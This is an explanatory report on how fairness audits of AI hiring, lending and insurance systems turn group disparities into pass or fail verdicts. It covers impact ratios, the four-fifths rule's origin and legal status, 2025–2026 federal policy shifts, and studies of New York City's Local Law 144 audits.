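# Setting pass marks for fairness metrics in AI audits when regulators have not set them

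## How an audit turns a disparity into a pass or a fail

A fairness audit of an AI system measures how differently the system treats groups of people, usually groups defined by sex, race or age. Companies use such systems to screen job applicants, set insurance prices, grant loans and decide who sees an advert, and several laws now require or invite audits of them. The measurement is mostly arithmetic, but judging the result is harder because some difference between groups nearly always turns up, and somebody has to decide how large is too large. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) names the EU's AI Act and New York City's law on hiring tools among the instruments that call for checks but give little guidance on judging the evidence.

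The audited company builds or uses the system. The auditor measures it and reports the result, and the regulator enforces whatever law applies. A reviewer is anyone who checks, approves or overrides the choices of the auditor or the company. This can be the regulator, an outside verifier or a monitor appointed by the parties to a legal settlement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who belong to the company, from external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. If the law does not set a pass mark, an external auditor who chooses one does so for a client.

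An audit's pass or fail depends on several decisions: which metric to compute, which groups to compare, what reference value to use, how large a departure from it to accept, and how to allow for chance. Changing any of them can reverse the result for the same system.

### The metrics

| Metric | Formula | Value at parity |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | people in the group who get the favourable outcome ÷ all people in the group | the same for every group |
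| Impact ratio | the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate | 1 |
| Parity difference | one group's rate − another group's rate, in percentage points | 0 |
| Equal-opportunity difference | one group's true positive rate − another's, where the true positive rate is qualified people selected ÷ all qualified people | 0 |
| Diversity score (a common form) | −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K) ÷ ln K, where each p is a group's share of the set and K is the number of groups | 1, when all shares are equal |

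An auditor can calculate the selection rate, the impact ratio and the parity difference from just each person's group and outcome. For the equal-opportunity difference, the auditor also needs to know who deserved the favourable outcome. A lender can partly learn this by waiting to see who repays, but it never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Similarly, an employer doesn't find out how the people it did not hire would have performed.

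A diversity score describes the make-up of a set, such as the people in a page of image-search results, where there may be no applicants and so no selection rate. If four groups each supply a quarter of the images, the score is 1. If one group supplies 70% and the others 10% each, the score is about 0.68. The formula treats equal shares as the ideal, so an auditor who thinks the images should match the workforce or the population would instead measure how far the groups' shares in the images are from their shares in that workforce or population.

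People disagree about which metric is fair. *I think this is fair* (2025) analysed the choices of 26 people without AI expertise, who judged a credit-rating model by pairing features such as gender or age with fairness metrics. None picked demographic parity, the comparison of selection rates that specialists use most. They chose equal opportunity 20 times, but they more often chose a test of whether a person's result would change if only the selected feature changed.

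### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a system screens 1,000 people from each of two groups, and selects 500 from group A and 420 from group B. The selection rates are 50% and 42%. The impact ratio for B is 42 ÷ 50, or 0.84, and the parity difference is 8 percentage points.

Whether that disparity is acceptable depends on the audit's tolerance, which is the largest departure from parity, or from a chosen target, that the audit accepts. The threshold is the value at which the verdict changes. A lenient tolerance accepts larger disparities than a strict one, so on the ratio scale 0.8 (a line from US hiring guidelines) is lenient and 0.9 is strict, while on the points scale 10 is lenient and 5 is strict. The same example system passes at 0.8 or 10 points but fails at 0.9 or 5 points.

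All four numbers are within the range people use. For the most common pairings of a feature with a standard metric, participants in *I think this is fair* set limits that averaged between 3.2% and 6%, which the researchers contrast with limits of 10% or 20% in expert practice. The sample was small and the limits varied widely, with some reaching 40% on metrics participants devised themselves, but the results suggest that people affected by these decisions would not find a 5-point limit unusual.

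Ratio limits and point limits can give different results when few people receive the favourable outcome. Suppose the system selects only 50 people from A and 42 from B, as it might for a job with many applicants. The rates are now 5% and 4.2%. The ratio is still 0.84, so the system still fails at 0.9, but the gap has shrunk to 0.8 points, well within both point limits. Even rejecting everyone in B would not breach a 5-point limit, because the gap would be exactly 5 points.

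The ratio can also miss a large disparity when selection rates are high. Rates of 95% and 80% again give a ratio of about 0.84, which passes at 0.8, although the system rejects members of the second group four times as often as members of the first. The 15-point gap fails either point limit. The protocol for auditing insurance prices in Huang and Hooker's *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) guards against both problems by setting one margin for the ratio and another for the gap. A company must meet both to pass.

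The choice of metric can matter more than any of this. In the earlier example, the system selects 500 people from A and 420 from B. Suppose that 600 people in A are qualified and the system selects 450 of them, while 500 people in B are qualified and it selects 375. The true positive rate is 75% in both groups, so the equal-opportunity difference is zero and the system passes at any tolerance, even though the 8-point gap in selection rates remains. Whether the auditor should regard that gap as harmless depends on how reliable the label "qualified" is, since it may reflect earlier bias.

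The way people are grouped can also hide a disparity. Suppose the system selects 50% of both men and women in A, but selects 240 of the 500 men and 180 of the 500 women in B. The women in B have a selection rate of 36% and an impact ratio of 0.72, which fails even the lenient limit that B as a whole passed. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) requires auditors of hiring tools to calculate ratios for such combined categories as well as for sex and race separately.

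Then there is the reference value. The impact ratio takes the highest group as its yardstick. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, work with a more general definition, in which a disparity is a group's average on some metric minus a target:

ε = E[M | G] − θ

Here M is the metric, G the group and θ the target. For selection rates, θ is the rate in the whole population. In the example that rate is 46%, so group B falls short by 4 points instead of 8, and the system now passes the 5-point limit it failed before. A tolerance is therefore incomplete without a stated reference value.

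Many systems score people rather than select them, so the auditor must turn the scores into selections before any of the ratios can apply. New York's rules use the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, an analysis from the firm Holistic AI, compared this method with the cut-off a recruitment company actually used, 50 on a scale of 100. They tested ten models for two attributes, sex and ethnicity, and required a ratio of at least 0.8. In 4 of the 20 combinations of model and attribute, the median and the real cut-off led to different verdicts for at least one group, and in 3 of those 4 the median missed the disparity.

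### Chance and size

If the system in the first example screened only 50 people in each group and selected 25 from A and 21 from B, the rates, the ratio, the gap and the verdicts at every tolerance would be the same as with 1,000 people. But the evidence would be much weaker. Selecting two more people from B would raise the ratio to 0.92 and turn a fail at 0.9 into a pass.

A disparity is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large, which by convention means less than 5% of the time. By the standard test for two proportions, a system that favoured neither group would show a gap of 8 percentage points or more about 42% of the time with 50 people in each group, but only about once in 3,000 audits with 1,000 in each. The gap is therefore significant in the larger sample but not in the smaller one. The evidence is also weaker when few people are selected, so the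 difference between 50 selections out of 1,000 in one group and 42 out of 1,000 in the other is not significant.

Practical significance is a judgement that a disparity is large enough to matter, whatever the sample size. A disparity can also be statistically significant without being practically significant. If a system screens 100,000 people in each group and selects 50% of one and 49.5% of the other, the gap is statistically significant, yet the impact ratio is 0.99 and few people would call the system unfair on that ground. Huang and Hooker point out that with enough data a significance test will flag any nonzero gap. Tang and colleagues also distinguish disparities an auditor can detect from unacceptable ones, and they test whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance instead of the usual test of whether it is zero.

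The audit must also settle who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur say the auditor can presume that the system complies and fail it only on strong evidence, or presume that it does not comply and pass it only on strong evidence. In the small example, the company passes under the first presumption but not under the second. The first also gives companies a reason to hand over as little data as they can, because limited data cannot provide the strong evidence needed to fail them.

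Huang and Hooker favour the second presumption. Their method, equivalence testing, comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that it works enough like the original. The auditor computes a range of plausible values for the disparity. The company passes if the whole range lies inside the tolerance and fails if the whole range lies outside it. Otherwise the result is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

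For 500 and 420 out of 1,000, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 4.3 to 11.7 points for the gap and from about 0.78 to 0.91 for the ratio. Each interval contains both limits on its scale. An auditor who uses only the measured gap would report a pass at the 10-point limit and a fail at the 5-point limit, while one who follows Huang and Hooker's rule would report neither a pass nor a fail at either limit, even though the sample leaves little doubt that a disparity exists. If the rates held steady, the whole interval would lie above 5 points with roughly 1,500 people in each group, and below 10 points with about 3,300.

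Systems whose true disparity is close to the tolerance are generally hard to pass or fail. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) simulates audits in which the auditor keeps sampling until there is enough evidence for a verdict. For these systems, the simulated audits often needed many samples and could end without a verdict on a realistic budget. Tang and colleagues therefore offer different tests for different purposes. One protects companies from a false finding of violation, which suits formal enforcement. The others accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real violations, which suits an early warning. A tolerance of 5 points can therefore be stricter or milder in practice, depending on which test is used.

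### What "no standard exists" can mean

People who complain that fairness audits have no standard may be describing quite different gaps in the rules.

Some laws require companies to address bias without specifying which of the measures above to use. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems, to look for possible biases and to prevent and mitigate them. Each company must then make every decision itself, starting with the metric, so two honest companies can produce reports that can't be compared.

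Elsewhere, the law names a metric but sets no tolerance for it. New York City's auditors must report impact ratios, so their reports share a metric, but no value of the ratio triggers anything under that law. DCWP tells employers that the law requires no specific action based on an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

In the third situation, an auditor borrows a limit from another field or another population. This is easy to overlook because the audit does state a number. Filippi and colleagues borrow openly. They note that New York's law sets no threshold, take 0.8 from established practice in hiring, and apply it to two new metrics they propose for scores. One of these is the share of all possible cut-offs at which a group's impact ratio reaches 0.8, and they require that share to be at least 0.8 as well. The second 0.8 is unrelated to the first, although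 the number is the same. They concede that there is no perfect way to choose the figure and that others are possible.

Jafta and colleagues tested what can go wrong when a threshold set for one population is applied to another. They simulated cities in which they knew whether the decision system was fair, and measured how often similar people fared worse in neighbourhoods where more of the protected group lived. Even a fair system scores above zero on this measure because chance alone produces some of these differences, and how far above zero depends on the city's geography. A threshold from one population, meant to flag 5% of fair systems, flagged up to 21% of them in another. When the researchers recalibrated the threshold for each city, the rate fell to between 3.4% and 6.2%.

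That result is most relevant to credit, insurance, policing and other decisions where location acts as a proxy for race or class. It does not prove that a plain impact ratio of 0.8 fails in the same way when it is applied to lending instead of hiring, because a ratio of selection rates is a simpler quantity and parity is 1 in every city. However, the usual selection rate varies between fields, and this changes the gap that a ratio of 0.8 allows. The allowed gap is 10 percentage points when the favoured group's rate is 50%, and 1 point when it is 5%.

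## The four-fifths rule and its use as a default

The 0.8 limit in the earlier examples is the four-fifths rule, also called the 80% rule. It began in California in 1972 as a way for enforcement staff to decide which employers to look at more closely. US federal agencies adopted it nationwide in 1978, and researchers later built it into software that people use well outside hiring.

### Where the number came from

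Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, looked for an official explanation of the 80% figure and found none. They did find an anecdote in Dan Biddle's 2006 handbook on employment testing, about the committee that drafted the guidelines for California's Fair Employment Practice Commission. Some committee members wanted a statistical test as the first step, but the commission's staff had no practical way to run one in every case. Members also disagreed about the ratio to require, with some favouring 70% and others 90%. The committee compromised on 80% and used it as a filter, so that an employer who met the ratio would not face a significance test.

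If the story is right, 0.8 was the midpoint between two positions, and nobody derived it from evidence about how much harm a disparity does. The stricter limit of 0.9 had supporters from the start.

By 1974 the office that oversaw federal contractors was using the ratio as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Several federal agencies enforced the laws against job discrimination, each with its own guidance on hiring tests. In 1978 four of them issued a common text, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They were the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor. Staff could work out the ratio by hand, which made it suitable for deciding which cases to look at first. Eleanor Holmes Norton, who then chaired the EEOC, spoke in an interview that year of the need to set priorities among as many as 80,000 investigations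 a year.

### The wording and its exceptions

Under the Guidelines, the agencies "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disparity that the employer must justify. They generally do not regard a rate above that threshold as such evidence. The rule covers groups defined by race, sex or ethnicity.

An employer must validate a hiring test only if the test has an adverse impact, usually with a study showing that it predicts or reflects job performance. Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that because validation is technical and expensive, employers had strong reasons to stay above the four-fifths threshold.

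The agencies followed up in 1979 with questions and answers that included a worked example. An employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and only the last indicates adverse impact, so a ratio of exactly 0.8 passes. The agencies added that the rule of thumb was "not intended as a legal definition".

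The agencies also allowed themselves to depart from the ratio in either direction. A smaller disparity can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. In the earlier example, where the ratio was 0.84 and the gap was statistically significant, the agencies could therefore still find adverse impact if they thought 8 percentage points mattered in practice.

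A disparity larger than the four-fifths rule allows may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. For example, an outreach campaign can bring in many extra applicants from one group and so lower its selection rate. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, enforcement agencies can look at a longer period or at results from the same procedure elsewhere. If an employer has not kept the data, the agencies can infer adverse impact when the group is underrepresented in the job.

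The Guidelines apply to selection procedures such as tests and screening tools, but not to recruitment. They also do not apply to discrimination by age or disability.

### How courts treat the ratio

Under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others, even without proof that the employer meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court interpreted Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to include the doctrine, and Congress added it to the statute in 1991.

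A disparate-impact case has three steps. The plaintiff first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The four-fifths ratio bears only on the first step, so a low ratio cannot establish unlawful discrimination by itself.

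The four-fifths rule carries limited weight even at the first step of a case. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan that it can make legislative rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so it could not have made 0.8 binding on employers. In 1988 the Supreme Court called the ratio no more than a rule of thumb for the courts, and Raghavan and Kim cite several appeals courts that took the same view. A ratio below 0.8 can get a case past the first step, though not always when samples are small. Meeting the threshold does not protect the employer, and Watkins and Chen cite a 2021 case in which a federal court rejected that defence because tests of statistical significance had shown a disparity.

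Courts mostly ask whether chance could explain the disparity, using standard tests such as chi-squared or Fisher's exact. The ratio can't show this because it doesn't account for sample size.

The four-fifths rule and a significance test can give opposite results. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, a firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The women's hiring rate is 0.67 of the men's, well below the 0.8 threshold, but chance would produce a gap that large about 10% of the time. The firm would therefore fail the four-fifths rule but pass the significance test at the usual 5% cut-off.

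Different significance tests can also give different results. In a 2016 case against San Francisco, one side's expert used Fisher's exact test and found no significant disparity, while the other's used the chi-squared test and found one. Courts therefore have no fixed formula and weigh the size of a disparity together with its statistical significance.

### From guideline to software default

Watkins and Chen trace the software version of the rule to a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues, *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*. Feldman and colleagues define a dataset as having disparate impact if the minority group's rate of favourable outcomes is at most 0.8 times the majority group's.

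This formula is close to the Guidelines but can give a different result. Suppose an employer selects 50% of the majority group, 60% of a second group and 42% of a third. Measured against the majority, the third group has a ratio of 0.84 and passes. The Guidelines compare it with the group that has the highest selection rate, which gives a ratio of 0.70, so it fails. A ratio of exactly 0.8 also fails under the formula, although it passed in the agencies' example. The formula has no exceptions for small samples, unusual applicant pools or smaller disparities that still matter.

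Software toolkits then spread the number. Watkins and Chen surveyed several in 2022:

| Toolkit | Suggested limit | Use beyond hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 0.8 to 1.25 | Any disparity measure, including ratios of error rates |
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | 0.8 to 1.25 | A tutorial on medical spending data |
| Audit-AI (pymetrics) | 0.8 | All fields, with the ratio described as a legal requirement |
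| H2O.ai | 0.8, or 0.8 to 1.25 in some tutorials | Broad use, though one paper questions the limit for measures other than the impact ratio |
| Fairlearn (Microsoft) | None | No default to carry over |

The upper limit of 1.25 is 1 ÷ 0.8, and it catches disparities in the opposite direction. Watkins and Chen put total downloads of the toolkits at more than 600,000, but over half were of Fairlearn, which has no suggested limit. Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and Audit-AI together had about 284,000. Download counts also don't show how many people relied on the default. Watkins and Chen found one data scientist who could not find a limit in Fairlearn and used the 0.8 from AI Fairness 360 instead.

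Aequitas's use of the four-fifths threshold is the furthest from the rule's original purpose, because a ratio of error rates measures something quite different from a ratio of hiring rates. *Navigating Fairness in AI Radiology* (Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) recommends the toolkit for auditing medical imaging systems, but the paper's formula does not specify a tolerance. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an AI tool screens chest X-rays of student visa applicants to Australia for tuberculosis. The tool wrongly flags 4% of healthy people overall, but the rate is 1.5 times as high for the 110,000 applicants from India.

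At a rate of 4%, the tool would wrongly flag about 4,400 Indian applicants, and at 6%, or 1.5 times that rate, about 6,600. The tool would fail the Aequitas limit of 1.25 at 6% but pass at 5%, when it would wrongly flag about 5,500 people. That is 1,100 more than at 4%, and those people could face delays or lose their visas. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb about hiring rates, so it gives no reason to think this harm is acceptable.

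Watkins and Chen object mainly that the field has confused a metric with a body of law. "Disparate impact" can mean the law, a court's finding that someone has broken it, or the analysis that leads to such a finding. Computer scientists also gave the name to a ratio. A developer who sees "disparate impact: pass" on a screen may believe that a system is lawful, even though nobody has chosen the right comparison population, tested for significance, examined the business justification or looked for a less discriminatory alternative.

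The confusion can also lead to the wrong remedy. Some toolkits can alter the data until the ratio passes, but a legal remedy depends on finding the cause of the disparity. Watkins and Chen worry that companies will treat a pass as proof of compliance and skip the more expensive work.

They concede that Feldman's team said it used the four-fifths value only for notational convenience, and that it is hard to prove the team's paper caused the toolkits' defaults. Their argument is strongest against documentation that calls 0.8 a legal requirement. It is weaker against an auditor who uses the same ratio under a different name and explains why 0.8 suits the case.

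### What the rule catches and misses

Raghavan and Kim argue that the ratio is a poor guide even if everyone understands its legal status, because it flags some practices that do little harm and passes others that do more. This is partly because of the effect of low and high selection rates described earlier. In their example, an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails, while one that hires 90% and 73% passes. For every 1,000 Black applicants, the first employer turns away 5 more than it would if it hired them at the same rate as white applicants, and the second turns away 170 more.

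Some of their objections apply to any comparison of selection rates, whatever the tolerance. A model that picks people at random will tend to pass, although it is useless for hiring. A company that scores applicants can choose a cut-off at which the groups' selection rates are similar, even though one group ranks lower. If recruiters then work down the ranking, they will tend to reach that group's applicants later, and the comparison won't detect this.

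The result also depends on the data used in the test. A model that meets the four-fifths ratio on applicant data from New York may fail on data from Atlanta, so no vendor can certify that its model meets the ratio everywhere. A vendor can also raise a group's measured selection rate by adding well-qualified members of that group to the test data, without changing how the model treats real applicants. When a tool searches a platform's profiles and recommends people to a recruiter, nobody has applied, so the auditor has to decide who counts as a candidate.

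These problems become worse when developers build models to meet the ratio. Originally, an agency used the ratio to check what an employer had already done. A developer can instead have a program search for the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.8, or keep removing data and rebuilding the model until it passes. The company may then never learn why the disparity arose. Raghavan and Kim suggest that some firms do this partly to avoid lawsuits. Their examples show how the ratio can mislead an auditor, but most are constructed, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

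### The case for a crude shared line

The main reply to critics of the four-fifths rule is that a crude threshold is easy to apply, predictable and better than none. An employer can check its own position in advance, and if every auditor uses the same threshold, a company cannot shop around for a more lenient one.

Raghavan and Kim accept part of this case. Simple comparisons of selection rates do not depend on labels such as "good employee", so past prejudice in those labels cannot hide a disparity. They also cite research showing that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in their disparities, and they think pressure to meet a parity test can push companies to look for less discriminatory models. They regard such tests as a reasonable starting point in court, provided that judges do not apply them mechanically.

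One of the original reasons for the rule no longer applies, though. California's staff could not run significance tests in every case, whereas any auditor can now do so in seconds. Auditors still need some limit on the size of a disparity to judge large samples, but the rule's history gives no reason to prefer 0.8 to, say, 0.85, except that people already know 0.8.

The reply is therefore convincing for a screening test, where a fail leads to further questions and a pass means only that the agency will probably spend its time elsewhere. It is much weaker when a pass serves as proof that a system is fair, because then nobody examines what the ratio leaves out.

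### Federal policy in late 2026

The rule is losing its official backing. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money.

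The department then turned to employment. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion issued on 9 June at the request of the EEOC's chair, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. It argues that because nearly every hiring procedure has some disparity, liability based on disparities alone will lead employers to make decisions based on race to keep their numbers balanced, and that the government may not push them to do that. Much of the opinion's criticism concerns validation, for which the Guidelines list between 19 and 34 essential items of documentation, depending on the type of study.

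The Office reinterpreted disparate impact as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, but did not declare the doctrine void. It would presume that requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and only "irrational or arbitrary" practices could lead to liability. Under that reading, even a very low impact ratio would rarely matter if the employer had a plausible business reason for its practice.

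Former leaders of the enforcement agencies have disputed this. According to *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the statute's disparate-impact provisions as enforceable, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows makes the more practical argument that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons the employer cannot explain, and that existing civil rights law is one of the few ways to hold anyone accountable for it.

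An opinion from the Office guides the executive branch, but it does not bind the courts and cannot repeal what Congress enacted in 1991. Private plaintiffs and civil rights groups brought most of the cases that shaped the doctrine, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact.

The Guidelines were still in effect when the Office wrote its opinion. NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* reports that the federal government's personnel office has since dropped references to them from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July 2026. The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines through two separate rulemakings. According to the National Law Review, the agency projected final action on the interpretive parts in November 2026, to take effect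 in January 2027. On that timetable, the four-fifths text remains in force in early December 2026.

Even then, the EEOC's withdrawal would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines. DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, pointed out that the White House's regulatory office extended the authority to collect information under the Guidelines in June 2026.

The EEOC has made or proposed other changes in the same direction. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also proposed to end the reports that employers file on the make-up of their workforces, which the law firm Seyfarth calls the federal government's most comprehensive source of such information. Auditors cannot calculate an impact ratio from these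 reports, because the reports count employees rather than applicants, but without them outsiders will find it harder to see which employers deserve a closer look.

State law does not depend on these federal changes. California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025, and they make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring and other job decisions in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. The statute sets no ratio, so employers there still have to decide how large a disparity they can accept.

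## New York City's hiring audits, which have no pass mark

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, and researchers studying the audit results have mostly compared the ratios with 0.8.

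### Who needs an audit and what they must publish

An employer or employment agency that uses a tool must have had it audited by an independent auditor within the past year. The vendor that built the tool has no such duty, although it may commission an audit itself. Under DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's list of frequently asked questions, an auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. DCWP does not approve or license auditors.

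The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement about job applicants or candidates for promotion. DCWP's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight would generally need no audit. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that the law can cover one employer but not another that uses an identical model, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

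A covered employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website. The summary includes the date, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. For each category, it lists the number of applicants, their selection or scoring rate, and the impact ratio. The employer must notify candidates who live in the city 10 business days before it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

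### Ratios for tools that score

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates impact ratios as in the earlier examples. The categories, which come from a federal workforce report, are two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their 14 combinations, so a full audit of one tool has 23 ratios.

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. Audits of these tools use the scoring rate, the share of a category that scored above the sample's median, instead of the selection rate. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and 318 of the men and 182 of the women score above the median. The scoring rates are 53% and 45.5%, so the women's ratio is 0.86.

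DCWP's first draft compared average scores instead. The department introduced the median in a second version, proposed in December 2022, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). About half of any sample scores above its median, so the method treats every employer as if it advanced half of its applicants. Given the same scores, an employer that interviews only the top 5% gets the same ratio as one that rejects only the bottom 5%.

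Filippi and colleagues constructed examples in which comparing the shares of each group that score above the overall median hides a disparity. In one, the lower halves of two groups have the same scores, but the upper halves centre on 70 in the first group and 80 in the second. The overall median is about 50, and half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is 1. If the scores in each upper half have a standard deviation of 4, an employer with a cut-off of 75 would advance about 45% of the second group and 5% of the first, a ratio of roughly 0.12. In another example, both groups average 50 but one group's scores are more spread out. A high cut-off favours that group and a low cut-off favours the other, but the impact ratio at the median is still 1.

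Their real data, on a recruitment company's 77,460 candidates, show smaller differences. These are the ratios behind the four split verdicts mentioned earlier, at a limit of 0.8:

| Model | Group affected | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the actual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

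Model 5 is the only case in which an auditor who used the median would have clearly passed a system that failed in practice. Model 1 is close to a tie. Model 3 would have failed at the median too, because the ratio for Black candidates there was 0.72. For model 2, the median showed a disparity that largely disappeared at the real cut-off.

Filippi and colleagues instead proposed two metrics that take every possible cut-off into account. One is the average impact ratio across all cut-offs, and the other, described earlier, is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio reaches 0.8. They took the 0.8 limit for both metrics from hiring practice.

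The same number can be much stricter when applied to a different metric. White candidates assessed by model 2 had an impact ratio of 0.88 at the median and 0.97 at the company's cut-off, which would satisfy even a strict tolerance. But the ratio reached 0.8 at only 79% of possible cut-offs, so the model fails the second metric for this group. That metric gives equal weight to cut-offs that no employer would use, such as one that rejects almost everybody. Filippi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the likely cut-offs, or testing only the employer's cut-off when it is fixed.

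### What the city left open

Besides requiring no particular ratio and no response to a low one, the city left open several decisions that affect the ratios themselves.

An auditor should normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use, but may use test data if there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP has set no requirement for statistical significance, so the auditor decides how many records are enough. It has set no requirements for test data either, to leave room for best practices to develop. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that some auditors had made up applicants' scores with a random-number function, which tends to produce similar selection rates across groups however biased the tool is. It also found that other test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

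Employers can also limit historical data to a region or a period if the audit explains why. Several employers can pool their records even if they hire for different jobs, and an employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. The published ratio may therefore reflect mostly other companies' applicants.

An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The exception exists because ratios for tiny groups are unreliable, but a percentage is a poor guide to reliability. In an audit of 50,000 applicants, a group of 900 falls below 2%, though it is easily large enough to detect a gap of 8 percentage points. In an audit of 200 applicants, a group of 5 is above 2%, so the auditor must include it. JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules* notes that DCWP's own sample tables include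 groups as small as four people.

The auditor must still justify the exclusion and report the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader could work out the missing ratio. Wright and colleagues found that employers had used this exclusion to omit 20% of impact ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

### The first count of published ratios

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on job sites. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it gives little evidence about employers of warehouse staff, for example.

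Because employers decide whether the law covers them, a missing report does not prove a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they asked employers to check the findings, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

Some employers had posted the same report as their vendor, which left 13 different reports containing 386 impact ratios. Nine were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues report that 96% were above 0.8, although these counts would make it nearly 98%.

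They doubt that the tools in use are this even-handed. Auditors said in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, although it may have stopped using the tool.

Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad report. The maximum fine for failing to publish is about $547,500 a year if each day counts as one violation, whereas a published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff or a federal agency bring a much more expensive case. A federal case is now less likely, as the previous section described, but private lawsuits remain possible. If employers do withhold reports for this reason, 0.8 works as an unofficial pass mark for publication, even though the city's law doesn't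 require a minimum ratio to use a tool. The evidence that they do comes from a few interviews and one withdrawn report, so it's suggestive at best.

### Forty-four reports and 116 audits

Gerchick and colleagues ran a longer search, covering July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so they searched employers' careers pages, job adverts and privacy policies, as well as auditors' websites. They compared lists with other researchers and tried different search terms. Six people spent hundreds of hours finding the reports and extracting their data. Some employers had posted a new audit at the same address as the old one, which erased the earlier results, so the team saved permanent copies.

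They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one job position as one audit. Eleven auditors had carried out the audits, and 31 organisations had posted the reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one. The law requires an audit every year, but they found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Much of the large difference between this figure and the earlier one arises because this one counts audits, while Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, about 30 per report. If nine in every 386 ratios are low and they fall at random, about half of all audits with 30 ratios will contain at least one low ratio. The two studies are therefore roughly compatible, and neither shows that hiring tools became less fair in 2024.

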